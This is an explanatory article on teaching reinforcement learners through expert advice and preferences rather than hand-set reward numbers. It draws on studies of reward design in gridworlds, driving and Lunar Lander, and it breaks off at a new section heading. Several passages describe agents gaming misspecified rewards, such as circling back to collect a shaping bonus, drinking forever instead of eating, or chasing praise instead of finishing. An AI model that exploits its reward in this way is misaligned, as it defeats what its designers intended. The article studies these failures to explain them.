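# Advising learning systems in the language of domain experts instead of reward numbers

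## What does it mean to advise a learning system in the expert's own terms?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to choose those numbers, but the people who know a task best, such as drivers, nurses or pilots, rarely think about it that way. One line of research lets these domain experts instead say what the system should do or prefer, in terms close to those they would use with a trainee.

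Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with two ways to teach a car about stop signs. The expert could say "completely stop at all stop signs - do not make a rolling stop" (slowing down without the wheels ever coming to rest). Or the expert could say that, at one specific sign, the reward for a full stop is twice the reward for a rolling one. Any driving instructor could give the first kind of advice, but only someone who knows how the learning algorithm works would think to give the second.

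The two statements differ in three ways. First, the instructor's rule covers every stop sign the car will ever meet, while the reward statement covers a single sign and somebody would have to repeat it for the next one. Second, the rule only ranks full stops above rolling stops, whereas "twice" specifies an amount. An expert who is sure of the order may not know whether the right factor is two or two hundred. Third, the rule is about conduct, which the expert has watched and practised, but a reward is a quantity inside the algorithm. Drivers never observe that quantity, so they can't use their experience on the road to check whether the reward statement is true.

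Odom and Natarajan add in a footnote that their framework can express both forms, so the choice depends on what the person can supply. The framework comes from *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013), in which an expert sorts actions, states or even rewards into preferred and avoided ones. The method then turns these preferences into constraints in a linear program. An American driver can list turning right at a red light as preferred and turning left as avoided. Someone guiding a vehicle over rough ground will find it easier to name regions to avoid, which is a preference over states. The expert can also leave some actions unsorted. In Odom and Natarajan's example of a yellow light, braking is preferred and accelerating is avoided, but the expert deliberately leaves out steering because the driver may be about to turn right.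 The method still uses numbers, but the algorithm has to find most of them.

### States, rewards and values at a stop sign

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the sign, and other traffic. An *action* is something the car can do in that state, such as stopping fully or rolling through. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "roll through whenever the crossing is empty".

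The system aims for the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole drive, and later rewards usually count for less. A *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step that it lies in the future. Take γ = 0.9 and some invented rewards: 2 for a full stop, 1 for a rolling stop and 10 for reaching the destination, which lies two steps ahead after a rolling stop and three steps ahead after a full one. The returns are then

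- full stop: 2 + 0.9³ × 10 = 9.29
- rolling stop: 1 + 0.9² × 10 = 9.10

and the car stops. Now raise the reward for arriving from 10 to 20. The totals become 16.58 and 17.20, and the car rolls through, although the reward for stopping is still exactly twice the reward for rolling. An expert who supplied that ratio, and supplied it correctly, would not have secured the behaviour that the plain rule asks for.

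These totals are *action values*: the return that the system can expect if it takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, write the action value as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V^π(s′) is the return expected from there under the policy π. The sum averages that expected return over the possible next states, weighted by their probability. Kunapuli and colleagues treat a preference between two actions as an ordering of these action values, so a rule about what to do can directly influence which action the system chooses.

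A person can also teach the system by driving. A recorded drive is a *demonstration*, and *inverse reinforcement learning* infers from demonstrations a reward function under which the driver's choices are best. Many reward functions usually fit the same drives. A reward of zero everywhere fits any drive, because it makes all actions equally good. Kunapuli and colleagues' basic method, without advice, produces this zero reward when the demonstrator moves at random.

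Demonstrations also carry over the demonstrator's bad habits. Odom and Natarajan remark that a driver who rolls through one stop sign is likely to roll through most of them. A reward function that explains this driving well will favour rolling through stop signs, even though the driver may know that one should stop. Kunapuli and colleagues make this a main argument for advice, because a person who is distracted at the wheel makes mistakes in real time but can consider a piece of advice at leisure.

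*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide learning but are not part of the true objective. If the car learns its route too slowly, a designer might add a bonus for reaching a certain crossing on the way. However, the car may then learn to collect the bonus for its own sake. In *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, Papudesi and Huber (2003) turned a human adviser's recommendations to a navigating robot into bonuses of this kind and worked out how large a bonus can safely be. Suppose the car has just reached the crossing, the destination is two steps away and worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Carrying on is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the car instead goes back one step and returns to the crossing, it collects the bonus b again and reaches the destination two steps later, which is worth 0.9b + 0.81 × 8.1. This exceeds 8.1 when b is greater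 than 1.71, and the best policy is then to go back and forth forever. For a final reward R that lies n steps away, the bonus has to stay below (1 − γ²)γⁿ⁻¹R, which a driving instructor could not be expected to guess.

### Advice among the other ways of teaching

Najar and Chetouani define advice as teaching signals that the teacher can communicate without executing the task, which separates it from demonstration. They acknowledge that other researchers have used the word loosely, for anything from if-then rules to praise and occasionally demonstrations. They distinguish general advice, which a person can give before learning starts, from contextual advice, which depends on the state in which the person gives it. "Stop fully at all stop signs" is general advice, while "brake now" and "that was too fast" are contextual and require somebody to watch the car, live or on a recording.

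| Way of teaching | What the person supplies | At the stop sign | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A number for each state or step | Full stop 2, rolling stop 1 | Choosing amounts and foreseeing how they add up over a whole drive |
| Rating | A score for behaviour just seen | "Seven out of ten" | Watching, and keeping to one scale |
| Comparison | The better of two recorded behaviours | "Drive A was better than drive B" | Watching both; no amount and no reason |
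| Demonstration | A performance of the task | Driving up to the line and stopping | Skill, access to the controls, few lapses |
| Correction | An improved version of what the system did | Taking over the brake | Watching the system and doing better |
| General advice | A rule or preference for a kind of situation | "Stop fully at all stop signs" | Putting knowledge into words and knowing where it holds |

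Comparisons also replace amounts with an ordering, and they have become an established way of collecting human feedback on a large scale. Researchers generally assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. In principle, they can also narrow down a reward function more than demonstrations can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains why in a proposition about rewards that are weighted sums of features. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as the others that begin in the same state, whereas a person can compare any two courses of action, wherever they begin. Comparisons can therefore leave a smaller set of possible reward functions. But the proposition concerns what all possible comparisons could establish together, and a person will make only a few of them. A comparison also leaves out the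 reason for the preference. Someone who prefers one drive to another because the car stopped at the sign cannot say so, and the system has to pick out the stop from all the other differences between the two drives.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made the one broad experimental comparison of the channels in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, three of them highway driving tasks, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions", which each score a whole cluster of similar situations and actions, and "descriptive preferences", which rank one cluster above another. The stop-sign rule is closest to a descriptive preference, since it ranks one class of behaviour above another without specifying by how much.

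The two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in a simulated swimming task. In some environments, agents trained on any of the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true one. The results are encouraging for advice, but no person described anything in the experiment. A program grouped the situations into clusters, described each cluster by its average true reward, and derived the rankings from the same averages. Accurate statements about whole classes of situations seem very useful to a learner, but the experiment used 10,000 clusters per data set, and it doesn't show whether a driver or a nurse could describe thousands of them accurately.

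### Where the idea comes from

The wish to teach machines in words is about as old as artificial intelligence. Turing (1950) argued that punishments and rewards "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because a pupil taught only by them receives no more information than the number applied. His example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted an additional, "unemotional" channel for orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. He also expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. John McCarthy (1959) made this a design goal in *Programs with Common Sense*, which proposed the "advice taker", a program whose behaviour people could improve merely by making statements to it, with little if any knowledge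 of how it worked. He held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can be capable of learning it. Most of the statements were to be declarative sentences describing the situation, with a few imperatives saying what was wanted. One reason was that the effect of a declarative sentence depends less on the program's current state, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

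According to Najar and Chetouani, the first working system of this kind dates from around 1981, when Hayes-Roth and colleagues gave a card-playing program its concepts, rules and heuristics as LISP expressions. Advice reached reinforcement learning in the 1990s. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an observer watch the learner and occasionally make suggestions in a simple programming language, which the learner then refined by trial and error. Good advice raised the expected reward at any stage of training. A US grant abstract from the same decade, listed on Grantome, describes a project to widen the "information pipeline" between people and learning machines, in which the adviser need not understand the learner's internals or be completely right. Some methods of the period still required numbers from the adviser, who had to set the size of the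 reward for taking the advice. Papudesi and Huber considered this a source of wrong policies and "a tad inconvenient" for human advisers. Shavlik later joined Kunapuli, Odom and Natarajan in the 2013 work, which brought advice to systems that learn from demonstrations and asked the expert only for preferences.

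## Why is it hard to state reward values?

The learner compares courses of action by their returns, which are discounted sums of rewards. The effect of any one reward value therefore depends on how often the system can collect that reward, on the discount, and on every other reward within reach. In the earlier stop-sign example, a larger reward for arriving made the car roll through the sign, even though the ratio between the two ways of stopping was correct.

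Whether a reward recurs matters at least as much. If a system can collect a reward r at every step forever, its return is r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is a hundred times r. A reward of 0.3 per step for waiting is then worth 30, more than a single reward of 10 for finishing the job. Lowering γ to 0.8 without changing either reward reduces the value of waiting to 1.5, so finishing becomes the better choice as long as its reward is no more than eight steps away.

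People who write rewards tend to picture a situation, ask themselves how good it is, and write down a score. The score may be sensible as a judgement of that moment, but problems arise when the algorithm adds the scores up.

### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The best evidence for this comes from a very small game called Hungry-Thirsty. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write rewards for it. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.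 A game lasts 200 steps, and the aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of them as possible.

The designer has to set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple correct choice is 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Participant P25 instead gave the maximum of 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst. P25 also thought it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. Each value is a defensible opinion about how the agent is doing, but the best policy under these values is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, without ever eating.

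A rough calculation illustrates why, though it ignores discounting and is not the one Booth and colleagues ran. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but rarely thirsty. If it is still thirsty in a tenth of the steps, it earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step on average. If constant drinking prevents thirst entirely, it earns 0.3 per step.

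Suppose the agent goes for food and the trip goes well. It walks nine steps while hungry but not thirsty, for a reward of 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It then eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, nine at 1.0 and the last at −0.35, for a total of 8.65. Walking back hungry and thirsty takes nine steps at −1 each, and drinking then adds 0.3. The whole trip yields 2.65 in 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, which is already less than the agent gets for staying put. Most trips fail, because the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the agent becomes thirsty on the way, it has to turn round and walk back at −1 per step. With these failed trips included, the average drops to −0.08 per step.

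| | Fed steps only | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Average per step (rough):* | | | |
| Staying at the water | 0 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Trips, food 9 steps away | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| Trips, food 3 steps away | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

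Under the true aim, the trips would keep the agent fed for roughly 45 of the 200 steps, while staying at the water would keep it fed for none.

P25's values fail because of the differences between them, even if P25 ranked the four situations correctly. The values −0.1, 0, −0.05 and 1 put the situations in exactly the same order, but by the same sums, trips to the distant food now earn about 0.16 per step and staying at the water earns nothing or slightly less, so the agent goes to eat. It is hard to see how anyone would judge those differences without doing the sums.

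How well a set of reward values works also depends on the layout. When the food is only three steps from the water, trips under P25's values score about the same as staying. The program moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, so a set of values could look fine in one trial and fail in the next for reasons unrelated to the participant's last change.

Another participant, P23, did see the problem but did not know how large a reward would cause it. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, since the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23's final values include 0.5 for exactly that situation. These values work when food and water are in adjacent corners but fail when they are in opposite corners, where the best policy is again to remain hungry and not thirsty.

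### How thirty practitioners fared

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They each received $40, with a $10 bonus for placing in the top ten. The first twelve worked on the 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the other eighteen used the smaller one.

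Booth and colleagues checked each participant's rewards by computing the best policy for them in every layout and comparing its score with that of the best policy under the plain count of fed steps. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) passed. With food and water at opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53% of these trained people had chosen four numbers that failed to encode the task. The smaller grid helped, but 8 of the 18 people who used it still failed.

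In the transcripts, 25 of the 30 participants said, in effect, that they were ranking the situations from better to worse. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The researchers consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards. Some of the numbers had even less basis. After settling the best and worst cases, one participant said of another case, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

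Almost everyone (97%) also added guidance, such as a reward for quenching thirst, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain count. Most kept editing after they had found rewards that encoded the task. This led to a different fault, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where rewards suit one learning algorithm or group of settings but do badly elsewhere. Twenty-two people had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every function these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. In the most extreme case, P20's early version, with values of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, gave about 138,000 fed steps over 5,000 training games. The submitted version, with −5, 15, 5 and 100, gave about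 1,000 with the same algorithm. The proportions of the two sets are not very different, and multiplying every reward by a hundred doesn't change the best policy, but it can disrupt learning, which is sensitive to the size of the rewards.

In computer experiments, the same team trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was practically unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical order. One reward function kept agents fed for about seven times as many steps at the lower discount factor as at the higher one. Changing the learning rate, which governs how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, reshuffled the ranking almost as thoroughly. So whoever chooses reward values has to choose them for a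 particular algorithm with particular settings, which a nurse or a pilot has no reason to know.

The study gave participants only an hour in an artificial gridworld, and Booth and colleagues concede that they looked at a single task. But the task's simplicity should also have made the reward function easier to write. Participants had only four numbers to set, understood the rules completely, and could have copied the task's exact measure of success into the reward function. Real tasks seldom have any of these advantages.

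### What published driving rewards imply

Reward design may be hard even for professionals with months to work on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications, mostly from leading conferences and journals, in which researchers had trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail and usually needed help from the original researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and related settings.

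Their first test doesn't require knowing the right reward values. It compares two courses of action that everybody would rank the same way and checks whether their returns match that ranking. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car.

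It is easy to accidentally design a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car on a 10 km trip earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 3 for a collision (invented numbers). A car that crashes halfway has already collected 5, so it finishes with 2, while a parked car gets 0. The penalty looks severe because it cancels three kilometres of good driving. A designer who weighs it against a moment of driving will not notice the problem, because the penalty has to outweigh all the progress before the collision.

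The second test asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Imagine a gamble in which the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. If p is high enough, driving has a better expected return than staying parked, and if p is low, it has a worse one. At the point of indifference the two are equal:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

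where G is the return. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

The ratio p/(1 − p) is then the number of successful trips per crash. Knox and colleagues add half a trip for the distance covered before the crash and multiply by the trip length. This gives the number of kilometres per collision, which one can compare with accident statistics.

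Suppose that a successful 10 km trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. This reward function easily passes the first test. The indifference point is a success probability of p = 50/60, or five successful trips per crash, which is 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per crash. A car that crashes every 60 km would therefore count as better than one that stays parked. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the return of a crash to about minus one million, a hundred thousand times the value of a successful trip. Someone asked how much worse a crash is than a good trip would be unlikely to give that figure, even if they knew exactly how safe the car should be.

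For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers travel between police-reported collisions. They took drivers aged 16 and 17, who have the worst record of any age group, and multiplied their risk by 37 to represent the effect of alcohol. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The human figures also leave out unreported minor collisions, which makes the teenagers look somewhat safer than they are, but hardly by a factor of 2,000.

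These results describe what the reward numbers imply, not necessarily how the trained cars drove. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic behaviour in the publications. They suspect that the designers would have noticed it and adjusted the numbers until it went away. All eight research teams that described their design process had set weights, trained the system, watched the result and changed the weights. This method catches faults that show up in the designer's own simulator, but a mistaken weighting of rare crashes may not show up there.

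One defence of lenient collision penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so if every crash carries a penalty of a million, the algorithm may correctly learn that it is better not to drive, and never improve. Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but instead of keeping the penalty lenient, they would start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Reward values are also hard to state because designers use the same penalty to express how bad a collision is and to keep a clumsy learner moving, and the right size for one purpose is wrong for the other. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, against the textbook advice that rewards should specify what to achieve and not how.

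A designer also cannot set the weights one at a time. Knox and colleagues say a driving reward may have to cover progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on other people, among other things. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car counts twice. Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero, so a car whose reward omits comfort is not penalised for the discomfort caused by hard braking and swerving.

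### Help with the numbers

If people can rank outcomes but cannot foresee sums, a tool that compares the two might help. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a complete course of action, such as one drive or one game. A person states preferences between pairs of trajectories, and the program checks whether the returns under a proposed reward function put each pair in the same order. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree and there are no ties, the score is

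$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Their example uses the returns from the last calculation: 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a 10% risk of crashing, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function puts this gamble above staying parked, and a sensible person puts it below. The other five of the six possible pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It reveals that something is wrong, but not how serious it is, since every pair counts the same.

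The researchers first tested the score on an easier task than writing rewards. Eleven practitioners saw two finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of twelve games. From the numbers alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and six of the eleven did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function." When they could also see the score, they were right 93% of the time and rated their mental workload at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Although the game's own measure of success stood in for the expert, the result suggests that even reading reward values is hard for practitioners.

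In a second study, closer to real design work, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven practitioners with advanced degrees to tune rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips to learn which landings a domain expert preferred, then adjusted the eight weights as often as they liked. After each change, all eleven saw the returns of both clips in every pair, and six of them also saw the alignment score.

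The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. Agents trained on weights from participants who had the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other participants' weights (p = 0.042). The participants with the score also reported a lower workload (2.81 against 4.07). But the work was still laborious, since they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without the score.

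Averages over so few people hide how much their results varied. In the group without the score, four people's weights never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth person's produced one 99% of the time. In the group with the score, three people reached 99% or more, and the other three reached 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference between the groups is therefore uncertain, and the spread within them is at least as informative. The weights for distance ranged from −2,000 to 3. One person in each group finished with a positive distance weight, which rewards flying away from the pad, and another person in the group without the score finished with a positive weight for crashing. None of these three people's weights produced a successful landing.

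Two participants happened to choose nearly the same weights:

| Feature | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| Landings on the pad | 0% | 100% |

The two sets of weights matched on landing, crashing, distance and contact with the ground. The first also subtracted a tenth of a point whenever an engine fired, to discourage waste. A flight in which both engines fire for 200 steps would lose 40 points this way, four times the reward for landing. Muslimani and colleagues did not test whether the fuel penalty caused the failure, and the tilt weights differ as well. That explanation would fit the other cases, in which a small number that recurs outweighs a large one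 that comes once. The alignment score would not have revealed the problem, because the failing weights scored higher (0.68) than the successful ones (0.62).

Another participant followed the textbook and rewarded only a safe landing. This reward describes the goal well, but the agents trained on it reached the pad in only 17% of attempts, presumably because they landed by chance too rarely to learn from it. Designers therefore risk changing the task if they add guidance to the reward, but without it the agent may not learn.

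Language models can now take over much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that the reward programs these models write and revise typically far surpass human-written ones. But somebody still has to judge whether the numbers express what people want. When two of the researchers watched the resulting behaviour, they found simulated robots that scored well but moved absurdly. One robot with a good score for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that a language model often failed to produce a well-aligned reward function in a single attempt, even from a very detailed description in words.

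### From practitioners to domain experts

Everyone who set or compared numbers in these studies knew machine learning. No one took part as a driver, nurse or pilot, and the "domain expert" in the Lunar Lander study was one of its authors. It is therefore an inference that domain experts would do as badly or worse, though researchers in the field generally take it for granted. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes reward design as largely restricted to experts in reinforcement learning, who still fall into common traps.

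The inference is plausible because the errors came from the step between judging single moments and predicting sums of rewards, and knowing the task doesn't help with that step. P25 made the error despite knowing that the agent had to eat. A nurse learns from years on a ward which of two situations is worse, but gets no practice there in predicting what a program will do if it meets one of them forty times and the other once.

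There is also some direct evidence about how people in general use rewards. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal, giving feedback either on isolated actions or while the learner was improving. The researchers compared two accounts of what the teachers expected: that the learner would try to collect as much reward as possible, or that it would treat each reward or punishment as a comment on the action just taken. The feedback fitted the second account better. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later reached the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. Booth and colleagues observed this habit in their trained participants, and they point out that earlier research had found it in people without such training.

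Comments of this kind can mislead an algorithm that adds up rewards. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, points out that people tend to give more praise than blame. A system that gives weight to distant rewards can exploit this surplus by continuing to collect praise instead of finishing its task, like the car that went back and forth to collect the bonus at its crossing. The trainer meant only to approve each action, but the accumulated reward gave the system a reason not to finish.

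Expertise can also make reward values harder to state. Nearly all of Booth and colleagues' participants damaged or complicated the simple Hungry-Thirsty task by adding guidance it did not need, partly out of professional habit. A layperson who had never heard of reward shaping might have written 1 for fed and 0 for hungry, and got it right. In Lunar Lander, though, the equally simple answer gave 17%, and someone without training would have had little idea what to change next. The simple answer also requires an exact measure of success, which Hungry-Thirsty provides. A nurse who wanted to reward good care on a ward would first have to invent one.

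## How does a rule become something an algorithm can use?

If preferring one action to another means giving it a higher action value, "prefer stopping to rolling" becomes an inequality that requires the value of stopping to be greater than the value of rolling. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy the inequality.

*Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005) presents a way to advise a learner, using a simulated soccer game with two attackers and a goalkeeper. In the researchers' earlier method, rules ended with a number. One rule required the action value of shooting to be at least 1 if the player was within 15 metres of the goal and had an angle of at least 25 degrees to the goalkeeper. To write it, the adviser had to know what a value of 1 meant in a game where a goal earned 2, a lost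 ball −1 and a missed shot 0. The new method kept the condition but replaced the number with "prefer Shoot to Pass".

A rule of this kind covers every situation that meets its condition, and a few inequalities can enforce it. The method estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of features, such as distances and angles, so the difference between two actions' values is also a weighted sum. Suppose the value of braking minus the value of coasting is wx + b, where x is the distance to a stop line, and the rule applies from 0 to 20 metres. A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so if the difference is large enough at 0 and at 20 metres, it is large enough everywhere in between. With more features, the same reasoning applies to the corners of the region the rule covers.

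After 25,000 simulated games, the players with preference advice scored better than those with value rules and those with no advice (p < 0.001 for both). The comparison between preference advice and value rules does not isolate the effect of the advice's form, because the content differed too. The preference rules ranked shooting and passing above all five alternatives in the right circumstances, while the value rules covered each of the six actions once. Maclin and colleagues also gradually reduced the penalty for departing from the advice, to 37% of its initial size after 2,500 games and to less than 0.01% by the end.

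These players could gradually rely less on the advice because they also received the true rewards for goals and lost balls. Kunapuli and colleagues designed their 2013 method for problems where nobody can write the reward function, so the algorithm has to work out the rewards as well.

### Demonstrations as inequalities

The method starts with a finite list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations indicate which action a\* the demonstrator takes in each state. The reward for each state is unknown.

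If the demonstrator's policy continues indefinitely, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. For all states at once,

$$v = r + \gamma P_{a^*} v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r = B\,r$$

v and r are lists with one value and one reward per state, P with the subscript a\* is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of B are discounted visit counts. Each is the number of times the demonstrator can expect to be in one state after starting from another, with later visits counting for less. If the car is certain to pass a crossing once, two steps from now, that visit counts as 0.81 under the discount factor of 0.9.

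The value of a state is therefore a sum of unknown rewards, each multiplied by a known visit count. Normally the problem is harder, because the rewards determine the best policy and the policy determines the visit counts. Kunapuli and colleagues hold the policy fixed at the demonstrator's, so only the rewards are unknown. They can then use a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns.

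The action value under the demonstrator's policy is then

$$q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma P^{s}_{a}\, v$$

where P with both labels is the row of probabilities for the next state. If the demonstrator acts well, a\* should have at least as high a value as any other action. Both sides of that comparison contain r(s), which cancels, and γ is a positive factor that can be dropped. What remains is

$$(P^{s}_{a^*} - P^{s}_{a})\,B\,r \ge 0$$

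Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when this inequality holds for every state and every alternative action. The result comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced this use of linear programming. The inequalities alone don't settle the rewards, since rewards of zero satisfy all of them. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward function that separates the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the others. In the version by Kunapuli and colleagues, the program is

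$$\max_{r,\,\xi}\; -\lVert r\rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_i \xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (P^{i}_{a^*} - P^{i}_{a})\,B\,r \ge \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0, \qquad |r_i| \le r_{\max}$$

with one inequality for each state i and each action other than a\*. The variable ξ is the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next best one, and the program tries to make these margins large. It also subtracts the total size of all rewards, so it gives a state a reward only where that improves the margins enough. The weight λₜ sets the exchange rate between the two aims, and r_max caps the rewards.

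These inequalities are also why the method can't learn from a random demonstrator. Someone who picks among three actions at random can expect the average of the actions' values. The program requires that average to be at least as high as each of the three values, which is possible only if they are all equal. No margin can then be positive, so the penalty on size reduces every reward to zero.

### Adding the advice

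Now the expert sorts some of the actions in a state j into a preferred set and an avoided set. The added constraint requires the worst preferred action to beat the best avoided one:

$$\min_{a \in \text{Pref}_j} q(j,a) \;-\; \max_{a' \in \text{Avoid}_j} q(j,a') \;\ge\; \zeta_j + \delta_j$$

This is equivalent to a separate inequality for every pair of a preferred and an avoided action, so two preferred and three avoided actions produce six. Each one takes the same form as the inequalities from the demonstrations:

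$$(P^{j}_{a} - P^{j}_{a'})\,B\,r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j$$

The margin δ is the smallest gap the user will accept. The variable ζ is the amount by which the gap in the program's solution exceeds δ, and the objective includes a term, λₐ times the sum of all the ζ, that rewards larger gaps.

Kunapuli and colleagues also drop the requirement that ξ be at least zero, so the demonstrator's action may turn out to be worse than another. If a driver always rolls through stop signs and the expert prefers a full stop, the old requirement would make rolling at least as good as stopping, while the advice would make stopping at least as good as rolling, so the two actions would have to tie.

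The paper compares ζ to the slack variables of other learning methods, which let a solution violate a constraint for a penalty. In the program as printed, however, ζ cannot be negative, so the gap can never fall below δ. With δ = 0, a preferred action may tie with an avoided one but cannot be worse. If the expert lists the same two states as both preferred and avoided, the program gives them equal values. The solution can violate a piece of advice only if the user sets a negative δ or removes the lower limit on ζ.

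### The rule at a stop sign

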